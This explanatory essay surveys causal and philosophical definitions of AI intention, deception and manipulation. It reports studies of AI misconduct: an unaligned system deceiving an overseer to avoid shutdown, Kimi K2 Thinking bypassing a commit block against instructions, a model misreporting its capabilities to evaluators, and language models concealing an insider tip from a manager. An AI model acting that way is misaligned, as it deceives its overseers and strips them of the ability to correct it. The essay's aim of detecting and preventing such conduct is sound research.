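Adding a node for craving between the content and the watching can separate the manipulative policy from the helpful one. If the craving were guaranteed anyway, showing everyone comedy would be just as good for the recommender as the manipulative policy, so under that policy it intends its users to crave. The helpful policy produces no craving. This agrees with how Ward and colleagues treat means in general. In another of their examples, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends the resistance as well as the coffee. But the judgement that craving is a bad way to get people to watch,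 and enjoyment a good one, has to come from outside the model.

### Two theorems

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in its own model its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened without the decision, possibly with some other facts held as they were. This qualification lets Suzy's throw count as a cause of a bottle breaking even if Billy would have thrown his rock had she not. So no agent intends an outcome it believes it cannot influence. The decision only has to be a cause in the agent's own model, so if T was already going to take plot B for reasons unknown to S, S still intended T's choice even though the lie changed nothing.

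They also prove that the path test for an instrumental control incentive is sound and complete for intention too, so a designer who removes every such path rules out both the incentive and the intention. The graph cannot show which of the two an agent has, since intention depends on the policy the agent actually follows.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Since it is difficult to inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that does not require knowing its beliefs or utilities. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when an experimenter guarantees that outcome, again with the smallest possible sets. The two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it finds a best policy under every such intervention, and if it switches policies only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions approximately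 at best. They may keep the same policy even when the outcome they intend is guaranteed, or change policy for no reason.

The first illustration comes from the video game CoinRun. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It still ran to the end when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was within reach, so it did intend to get the coin.

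They also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it hinted at the fruit and stopped once the user said it, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

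The behavioural test gave a doubtful result in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, like the driver who did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome, which the test cannot detect.

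### Later attempts to find out why a model acted

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the behavioural test into multiple-choice benchmarks. For example, a model that advises a user with a headache to take a painkiller scores a point for helpful intent if it switches to another helpful answer on learning that the user has already taken one. The largest models came close to a perfect score and the smallest did worst, so the score partly measures competence.

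Their benchmark for unethical means includes a question about a user who wants a better job, but the only suitable one belongs to the user's boss. One possible answer is to spread rumours about the boss. A second version of the question removes that obstacle. Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intent, below what random answers would get, although it typically chose the unethical option in both versions of a question. An agent that keeps spreading rumours when they no longer serve any purpose does not intend that purpose, but this hardly makes it safer.

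Watching a system without intervening reveals even less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what an observer can infer. In its example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments turn out, and must now treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the world fit everything observed so far, but one gives the treatments success rates of 20% and 80% for these patients, while the other gives 80% and 40%. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

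Interventions work better, though their results are often a matter of degree. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model cross a grid where a locked door blocked the way. The model picked up the key in every run with the door, and still did so in 17% of runs when the door was removed and the key was useless. The door therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the model's tendency to pick up the key.

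Aditya and Gerson found a case in which a model's behavior had several reasons behind it. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and gave it files showing that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible motives together. The requirement of a smallest set was designed for this pattern, which also appeared in the example of Alice's donation. They also warn that it is hard to know what an edit to a prompt changes, which was the problem in the C-4 case.

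Intentions matter in such investigations because the right response depends on them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour by AI models that turned out to have innocent explanations. It also describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which was told to commit a code change but found existing errors blocking it. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block in a way that broke its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests it was avoiding work. But it never took an opportunity to narrow the review that might have caught it, so the investigators found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would object.

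Looking inside the models has not yet replaced this kind of investigation. Anthropic had AI agents predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript. Some researchers doubt that there is a single fact about what a system intends. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A system's intentions would then depend on the formal model used to describe it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already accept this for the trolley case, and one formal model can still predict a system's reactions better than another.

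### Does manipulation have to be intended?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can manipulate without intending to. Carroll and colleagues quote Susser and others, who define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Whether manipulation has to be covert is a separate dispute. On this definition, S must intend to exploit the weakness as well as intend T's choice, since the honest S also intends T's choice. In the two-plot case, the bypass would meet this requirement if the graph had a node for the quirk being triggered, because S would have no reason to act if the quirk were going to be triggered anyway.

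For AI systems, one could look for the intention in the designer instead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) does this for deception, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. But by this test, the recommender that learned in training to change users' opinions would not do so intentionally, because its designers wanted only to suit users' interests. Carroll and colleagues are concerned with this kind of case, in which a system manipulates people though no human meant it to.

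Other accounts require less. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, and need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. The recommender fits this description well because it intends people to watch, and its utility is the same whether it pleases them or hooks them. Anthropic has already used this category in reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models. It identified recklessness, which it describes as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, as a recurring problem.

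Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care. On his account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the target. For example, people who share fake news to show which group they belong to may not want anyone to believe something false. They can still manipulate without intending to deceive, because they do not choose what to share with the aim of revealing reasons.

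The causal test can check whether the intention this condition requires is missing. Suppose S reports a flood every year, whether or not there is one. In a year with a flood, the report is true and gives T a good reason to move. But S would have made the same report without a flood, so it did not speak in order to inform T. On Klenk's view, this true report looks like manipulation, while the same words from a speaker who reports only real floods do not. The same goes for a recommender that happens to show people what they like but would have switched to addictive content for a slightly higher score. Some will find it odd to call an accurate report or a good recommendation manipulative, but the alternative is to wait until the indifferent agent does some harm before calling it manipulative.

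Another way to relax the requirement comes from law. Ward and colleagues, following the legal scholar Hal Ashton, distinguish direct intent, which covers only results the agent wants, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of those results. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. If it also covered indirect intent, S would count as intending T's loss from the lie, the threat and the bypass, provided S knew what the plots were worth to T. But S would also count as intending to drive T away with smoke from burning stubble, if it knew the smoke would do so, and burning stubble is not manipulation. Indirect intent is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible for a harm than for deciding which kind of influence caused it.

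Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness does the first of these jobs without mentioning intention. For a bad outcome, an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, the degree of blame is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is how much more likely the outcome is under $a$ than under $a'$ (or 0 if it is no more likely), $c$ is the cost of carrying out an action, and a larger $N$ makes cost count for less. If keeping quiet takes no more effort than lying, the lying S has a degree of blame of 1 for T's loss. If S's only alternative to burning the stubble is to cart it away at an extra cost of 3, and $N$ is 10, its degree of blame for T's loss is 0.7.

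The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug by what the doctor would have believed after reading them. By the same standard, an agent that never checked how its influence works could still be to blame for the result.

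## Deception: causing false beliefs

When S reports a flood, it intends T to take plot B whether the flood is real or invented. The difference is whether the belief T ends up with is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a traditional definition: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary's simpler definition, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Lewis and the Christians. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, so she has unintentionally caused him to have a false belief. Some philosophers call this deception, but many would say only that she misled him.

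Causal games do not usually represent beliefs, so a causal definition of deception has to identify beliefs from behaviour. One such definition does not require intention, but a later one does.

### What T would do if it knew

In their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues use the influence incentive to define deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions. They imagine letting T see the fact in question for itself, which means adding an arrow from that fact, $V$, to T's decision. At an equilibrium, S has an incentive to signal $V$ to T if

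1. S has an influence incentive on T's decision, and
2. S would have no such incentive, at any equilibrium, if T observed $V$.

The second condition ensures that S's influence depends entirely on T's not knowing $V$. S has an incentive to deceive T about $V$ if, in addition, T acts differently from how it would act if it observed $V$ and S behaved as before:

$$D_T(\pi^S,\pi^T) \neq D_T^{\,V\to D_T}(\pi^S,\hat\pi^T) \quad \text{for every best response } \hat\pi^T \text{ to } \pi^S$$

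The superscript marks the model with the extra arrow. Therefore, nobody can have an incentive to deceive T about something T already observes.

In the shutdown game, S is an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and T is a human who can shut it down. At the equilibrium, S always helps so that T will not shut it down. An unaligned S gets 9 by helping and would get −9 by refusing. If T could see S's type, T would shut down every unaligned system and no aligned one, whatever S did. S's actions would then no longer influence T's decision, so S has an incentive to signal its type. T would also shut S down half the time instead of never, so S has an incentive to deceive T. T gets 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, which averages 0 at the equilibrium and would average 1 if T could see S's type.

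T knows here that S always helps, so it learns nothing from S's help and still thinks S is as likely to be unaligned as aligned. T isn't fooled in the ordinary sense, so the definition covers keeping T ignorant as well as misinforming it. Ward and colleagues want a standard this strict for safety-critical systems.

The vault game shows how deception can arise as a side effect. S earns 1 for giving coordinates that T cannot interpret, so T has to guess whether the diamond is in the vault and is right half the time. If T could see inside, it would always be right, and nothing S said would change its answer. S therefore has an incentive to deceive T about the diamond, even though S earns 1 whatever T guesses.

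In the intelligence-report game, S doesn't know the fact it conceals. S gets 1 if the human commander, T, holds fire and −1 if T launches. T gets 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or for holding fire when it doesn't, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the report predicts an attack with probability 0.3. If S blocks it, T never launches and S gets 1. If S passes it on, T launches 30% of the time and S averages 0.4. So S blocks the report and has an incentive to deceive T. If the probability is 0.7, T would always launch without the report, which would give S −1, so S passes the report on and averages −0.4. T then acts just as it would with direct access to the report, and S has an incentive to signal but not to deceive.

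Ward and colleagues base their definition on truthfulness, which means conveying the facts, rather than honesty, which means conveying what one believes. A definition based on honesty would exclude the intelligence report, because S has not read it, but it would also exclude a system that misled others by first manipulating its own beliefs. However, under a definition based on truthfulness, even an honest but fallible adviser can have an "incentive to deceive". Suppose S always reports the reading of a flood gauge that is sometimes wrong. T would act differently in some years if it could see the plot, so S has such an incentive.

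### When truth is best for the target

S's policy is truthful about $V$ if, however the other agents best respond, T acts as if it had observed $V$. Ward and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where S has a signalling incentive, S has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. They also prove that T does best when S is truthful, provided that S affects T's utility only through T's decision. This is because T can always ignore $V$ and act as before, so observing $V$ cannot make T worse off.

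Ward and colleagues write the theorem's condition as an equality of conditional probabilities, $\Pr(U_T \mid D_S, D_T) = \Pr(U_T \mid D_T)$. Taken literally, this can fail even in the shutdown game, because S's type affects both S's action and the utility T gets from its choice. The condition has to mean that intervening on S's action while holding T's decision fixed would leave T's utility unchanged. The theorem also requires $V$ to be the only thing S could tell T about. If S can send only one message and T has to decide both a small matter and a large one, T may be better off with the truth about the large matter than with a policy that is truthful about the small one.

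Offers and threats violate the condition because payment and fire change what the plots are worth to T. Suppose T can see for itself that plot A is dry. T gets 3 if S does nothing, 3.5 if S makes the offer and 2 if S makes the threat. T knows all the facts in each case, so more truthfulness from S could not make up for T's loss from the threat.

The signalling test separates deception from bargaining in the same way. Suppose again that plot A floods one year in five, that nine speakers in ten are honest, and that S, the tenth, always reports a flood. T takes plot B 28% of the time. If T could see plot A, it would take plot B only in the 20% of years with a flood, whatever S said, so S has an incentive to deceive. If S had to pay a fine of 3 for false reports, it would report only real floods. T would then take plot B only in flood years, and S would have an incentive to signal but not to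 deceive. Seeing plot A would not stop T from responding to an offer, a threat or a triggered quirk, so in those versions S has no incentive to signal or to deceive.

The test fails when S mixes bargaining with bluffing. Suppose S can burn T's crops nine times in ten, T can't tell when, and S makes the threat every time. Plot A is then worth 1.2 to T on average (3 − 0.9 × 2), so T gives in and takes plot B. If T could see whether S had the means, it would ignore the threat one time in ten, but S would still influence it the other nine. Because some influence remains, S has no signalling incentive, so under the definition it has no incentive to deceive, even though it deceives T when it bluffs. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate two purposes served by one move without modelling beliefs explicitly.

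### Adding intention and belief

The later definition does include beliefs. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, S deceives T about a proposition $\phi$ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. S does not believe $\phi$.

In the causal sense already defined, S intends an outcome if S would have no reason to prefer its policy to some alternative if that outcome were guaranteed. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ was false.

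Their example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 if it does what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). At the equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack.

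When S is weak, all three conditions hold. T doesn't attack, which is what it would do if it had seen that S was strong. It would attack if it had seen that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S averages 2.9 by always defending, compared with 2.8 under the honest policy of retreating when weak. If T were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would average 3, so S intends T not to attack. S also does not believe that it is strong.

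However, condition 3 holds only because S defends whatever its type, which by the behavioural test means that it has no belief about its own strength. Even a strong S would not count as believing that it is strong. This doesn't matter in the war game, because T's belief is true when S is strong. But condition 3 therefore excludes only speakers whose behaviour depends on $\phi$, such as the adviser who reports what a faulty gauge shows.

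By the same test, T counts as believing that S is aligned in the shutdown game, because T leaves S on and would shut S down if it saw that S was unaligned. Yet T gives only a probability of one half to S being aligned. Conversely, if plot B were worth 5 to T, T would choose it whatever it thought of plot A, so S could convince T of a flood that never happened without deceiving T under the definition.

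Other approaches to belief would treat some of these cases differently. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* (2025) represents a listener's belief as probabilities. The listener updates them after each statement with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state of the world by how likely the speaker would be to make the statement in that state. In the case with nine honest speakers in ten, the report raises T's probability of a flood from 20% to about 71%, which is a large error in a dry year. In the shutdown game, S's help leaves T's probability at 50%, so S has concealed something without giving T a new false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) stays closer to the behavioural test, and attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system will do. It also mentions the rival view that a belief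 requires an internal structure that represents the proposition.

Another gap is that the conditions require S to intend T's decision but not to cause T's false belief. Suppose blight, which strikes one year in ten, has cut the value of plot B from 2 to 1. S knows this and T doesn't. S pays T 1.5 to take plot B and doesn't mention the blight. T accepts, but would have refused had it known, because the blighted plot and the payment are worth 2.5 together and plot A is worth 3. S intends T's choice in the blighted years, relative to a policy of paying only when plot B is healthy. All three conditions therefore hold, even though T already believed plot B was healthy before S made the offer.

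### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues used this definition to compare two ways of preventing deception. One was to train S with a path-specific objective, here by cutting the path from S's decision to T's during training. The other was shielding, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if a check of every possible setting of the game shows that S never deceives T under the new policy.

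They tried both methods on the war game and on a betting game. In the betting game, only S can see a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and T bets on what it is. S gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more if T bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). Even if S lies on those occasions, T does best to follow S's report, because it is still right 90% of the time.

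Without any safeguard, S learned to deceive in both games, but it did not when trained with shielding or with the path cut. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy. In the betting game, only shielding did. The agent trained with the path cut learned nothing useful there, because it could gain only by influencing T.

These are proofs of concept. Each game lasts one round, T's policy is fixed, and the best policies are simple enough to work out by hand. Checking every setting would be impractical in a large game, and shielding needs a safe policy to start from. A shield also blocks only what its definition covers. In the two-plot case, it would stop S from lying but allow the threat and the bypass, because neither gives T a false belief. Cutting the path would remove S's reason for all five moves, including the honest report.

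### Lies, omissions, misleading truths and bluffs

The definitions agree about an ordinary lie but not about much else:

| Case | Incentive to deceive | Intention-based definition | Traditional definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S reports a flood when plot A is dry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S reports a real flood but would have reported one anyway | Yes | No | No |
| S honestly reports a flood after misreading a gauge | Yes | No | No |
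| A weak S defends in the war game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S threatens a fire it cannot set, but usually could | No | Yes | Yes |
| S blocks an unread report that predicts an attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| S gives coordinates that T cannot interpret | Yes | No | No |
| S pays T to take plot B and keeps quiet about the blight | No | Yes | Disputed |

Many of the differences arise because an incentive to deceive is a property of S's whole policy, while the other two definitions apply to single occasions. A designer who wants assurance about a system before releasing it therefore has reason to prefer the definition based on incentives, but someone who wants to know whether S deceived T on a particular occasion needs one of the other two.

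In the intelligence-report game, the intention-based definition departs from tradition by requiring only that S not believe $\phi$, rather than that S think $\phi$ false. The philosopher Thomas Carson defends this weaker requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in its support: Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael seems to have deceived her.

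All of the definitions can count a misleading truth as deception. S might say, correctly, that the river burst its banks last night, knowing that the water ran off on the far side from plot A. The causal definitions depend only on how T acts, not on what S's words mean, so this counts as deception wherever the equivalent lie would. Philosophers generally agree that deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

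Silence is a harder case. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes a logic in which an agent can deceive someone by not telling them something. It has one operator for an agent who changes something and another for an agent who allows it to stay as it was, as S does with T's mistake about the blight. The causal conditions do not include this distinction, and they leave out whether S had any duty to speak.

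The experiment in *Four Bridges* (2026) scores silence separately from deception in a game where an AI agent knows which room is deadly. One score records how much the agent discloses, from nothing, through steering others away without explanation and hinting at danger, to naming the room. The scheme also records deceptive acts, such as proposing that a particular agent go to the deadly room, calling a safe room deadly, or volunteering for the deadly room while going elsewhere. An agent that says nothing gets the lowest disclosure score but has not committed a deceptive act, whereas an agent that denies knowing anything has. Keeping the two records separate seems sensible, because a single verdict on omissions would lose this information.

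A bluff deceives only if it works. Carson imagines two cynical negotiators who both know that "That is the highest I can go" means nothing. He argues that such a statement isn't a lie, because the speaker does not vouch for its truth. Under both causal definitions it isn't deception either, since the listener ignores it. But a listener who knows that someone would bluff can still be deceived. In the war game, T knows that S defends whatever its type, yet T leaves a weak S alone because S is usually strong.

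Another hard case is a lie that turns out to be true. Suppose S thinks plot A is dry and reports a flood to get T to move, but plot A had flooded overnight. T's belief is true, so this is not deception under the traditional or the intention-based definition. *AI Deception* (2025) compares T's belief with S's belief instead of with the facts, so its definition can cover this case. That definition requires the belief to change the listener's actions in the speaker's favour, which excludes the vault case, but it doesn't require intention.

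### Misinformation as a separate kind of action

In a causal game, lying is an ordinary action that can be identified as a lie only by its effects. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026), which deals with planning against deceptive opponents, instead models misinformation as a separate type of action. An agent can investigate a variable, change it, or misrepresent it. If S misrepresents a variable, its actual value doesn't change, but any other agent that later investigates it sees the value S chose, whether or not that value is correct.

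Their example is the party game Mafia, in which players with hidden roles vote one another out. Claiming to be the Detective doesn't make a player the Detective, but it may change how others vote. An agent that had only noticed that confident claims correlate with real roles would be easy to fool. One that understood the causal structure could ask which roles would give a player a motive to make the claim. Even a loyal player may falsely claim the role, to protect the real Detective.

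In the two-plot case, the model would represent the lie as misrepresenting the flood variable and burning the crops as changing the state of the world. This distinguishes the two without testing what T would do if it knew more. However, the modeller has to decide in advance which actions are misinformation. The model also has no separate action for withholding information, and misleading truths are hard to represent in it. Fritzen and colleagues propose searching possible sequences of moves for the best plan, but they report no experiments, and the search grows exponentially with the number of actions and agents.

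### Beliefs about beliefs

A liar has to think about what the listener believes. According to *AVCORP* (2026), which concerns AI agents that other agents or users try to deceive, a deceiver reasons one level above its target. To detect deception, the target therefore has to ask what the speaker wants it to believe, and why. A double bluff requires another level of reasoning. In a standard example, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to distrust him and conclude that he is going to Minsk. Pavel has deceived Trofim if Trofim draws that conclusion.

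Ordinary causal games can represent deception only in a limited way, because they assume that every agent knows which game it is in. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (multi-agent influence diagrams). In their models, each agent has its own version of the game, which includes what it thinks the other agents believe, what it thinks they believe about its own beliefs, and so on.

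They illustrate this with an AI system that misunderstands a test. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and otherwise low ones. A human evaluator can see which it has, and wants to find out whether it reports them honestly. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying the system. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. But it thinks the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system and can't see its capabilities. So it always reports low capabilities and expects the human to deploy it every time. In fact, the human deploys it only when its capabilities really are low, which is 90% of the time.

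This outcome is not an equilibrium in either the real game or the one the system imagines. Nash equilibrium in the combined model isn't much help, because it allows the system to expect the human to act at random in the imagined game. Foxabbott and colleagues instead start at the deepest level of belief and work outwards. They suppose the system thinks the human expects honest reports. A human who expected this would deploy only systems that report low capabilities, so the system always reports low capabilities. The real human anticipates this, checks the report against what they can see, and deploys only an honest system.

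Foxabbott and colleagues' example shows the difference between attempted and successful deception, though they do not offer a new definition. The highly capable system tries to deceive the human and fails, so this is not deception under either causal definition. In an ordinary causal game, the attempt would make no sense, because the system would know that the human could see its capabilities. An evaluator would still want to know about the failed attempt, since the same system might succeed against someone who couldn't see its capabilities.

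### Does the target's ignorance matter to a language model?

One way to apply the signalling test is to tell the target the fact and see whether the speaker still conceals it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a similar experiment with two open-weight language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the models read that Amy knew only what was in Alpha's report. In the other, they read that she already knew about the tip.

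On average, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The size of the difference depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was only 8 and 1. Still, both models favoured concealment more when it could mislead someone, even though Alpha stood to gain or lose nothing from either answer.

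Shkolnikov measured the model's preferences before it generated text, because language models usually select words partly at random. In a separate test about the contents of an equipment log, models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had ranked the true one higher, so counting false answers would overstate how often a model prefers to mislead.

The reason the models preferred concealment was harder to establish. When concealment protected the gains from the trade, instructing Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points. If the model were concealing the tip for profit, the effect should have reversed when concealment forfeited those gains, but the preference still rose by 3 points. Qwen showed the same pattern, with rises of 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they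 had registered the payoffs. It still suggests that a model can be sensitive to what its listener knows without pursuing the goal in its instructions. To apply the intention-based definition, an experimenter would also need evidence of the goal, which would require guaranteeing Amy's response and seeing whether the model still concealed the tip.

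## Manipulation as bypassing or corrupting reasoning

Triggering T's quirk gives T no false belief, so it is not deception. We would ordinarily call it manipulation, a word that also covers much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) opens with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons. He might instead charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her confidence in her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. The main proposals are that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, tricks the target into a faulty state of mind, is pressure short of coercion, or is hidden influence.

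### Bypassing reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls it the dominant view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. He reconstructs the thinking behind it roughly as follows:

1. Manipulation is wrong, at least other things being equal, and rational persuasion is not.
2. So rational persuasion is never manipulation.
3. Rational persuasion works by engaging the target's rational capacities.
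4. So manipulation always bypasses or subverts those capacities, and this is what makes it wrong.

The last step does not follow. Even if manipulation is never rational persuasion, it might engage the target's reasoning in some other way, as a lie does. When S invents a flood, T compares the two plots correctly, but with a false figure for one of them. The step from 1 to 2 is also doubtful, because people can misuse a normally innocent activity.

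The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it is weak, depending on what counts as reasoning. Gorin's list of rational capacities is fairly uncontroversial: revising one's beliefs logically, weighing options against one's beliefs and values, adjusting to new information, and acting on one's conclusions. Taken literally, bypassing these capacities means that they play no part in what the target does. Triggering T's quirk does this, and hypnosis and subliminal advertising would too if they worked as well as people imagine. None of Irving's tactics does, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. Gorin adds the case of a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes. The tactic works only because voters reason that he shares their values.

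A looser version of the view is that manipulation bypasses conscious, unemotional deliberation. This covers guilt trips, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs and appeals to imagine being on the receiving end of one's own behaviour. Few people think these are always manipulative. If we instead count emotion as part of reasoning, we need a way to tell acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is close to the question the account was meant to answer.

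Habits and mental shortcuts cause a similar problem. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that people usually believe credible sources without deliberating. They also choose options because they recognise them, which is rational when recognition is a good guide to quality. Speakers who rely on their listeners' shortcuts are not usually manipulating them.

The hardest cases are nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear the first figure. A cafeteria manager can put the salad at eye level. Defenders of nudges argue that these influences are unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry replies that some bumping is also unavoidable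 on a crowded train, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that inevitability is not enough to defend a nudge, but not that all nudges are manipulative. Putting the salad at eye level works because people tend to take whatever is in front of them, and so does an app that queues a driver's next job by default. If only the app is objectionable, the reason can't be that it bypasses deliberation, because the salad's placement does too.

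The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats bypassing as a matter of degree. He defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. This definition does not condemn every influence that bypasses some reflection, but we still have to decide how much reflection is sufficient.

### Manipulators with good arguments

Perhaps manipulation doesn't have to bypass reasoning, and can subvert it instead. Gorin considers three versions of this idea and offers counterexamples to each.

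In the simplest version, the manipulator puts the target into a state that prevents clear thinking, as when officials frighten the public to get a security bill passed. But some manipulators exploit a weakness that is already there. In Gorin's example, a doctor has decided not to give a scarce treatment to a 90-year-old patient who insists on it. To avoid upsetting her, he says that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she turns it down.

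The next version covers the doctor's case, because it requires only that the influence prevent the target's reasoning from serving the target's own aims. The patient wanted any treatment that might extend her life, and the doctor's wording led her to refuse one. But this version does not cover a case in which James influences his cousin Jacques, because Jacques reasons carefully and acts on his own values. James stands to inherit money from Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, intending them to lead to Jacques's suicide, and they do.

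One could reply that Jacques was wrong about what he had reason to do, and that the purpose of reasoning is to find the reasons that really exist. Gorin therefore describes two manipulators whose targets have good reasons for what they do. In the first case, a man plans to tell his victim an outrageous lie in two months. He gives the victim sound arguments and sensible advice to win their trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the second, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, but she campaigns for whatever other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively. Once elected, she pursues emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reason to support them.

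These cases show that someone can manipulate by giving good reasons. However, the voters did not know what the candidate would do in office, which mattered to their choice, and the man was building trust that he intended to abuse. A defender could argue that the influence is manipulative because of these facts, and that they still involve a failure to respect the target's reasoning.

Massimo Renzo develops a view of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulators use the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with the target's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the target either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Whether S's lie counts as manipulation depends on which reasons are meant. After the lie, T does what its beliefs support but not what the facts support. If only interference with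 T's response to reasons as T sees them counted, the lie would not be manipulation.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers, of which the main ones are belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant.
- Desires should match a person's beliefs about what they have most reason to do.
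- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it.

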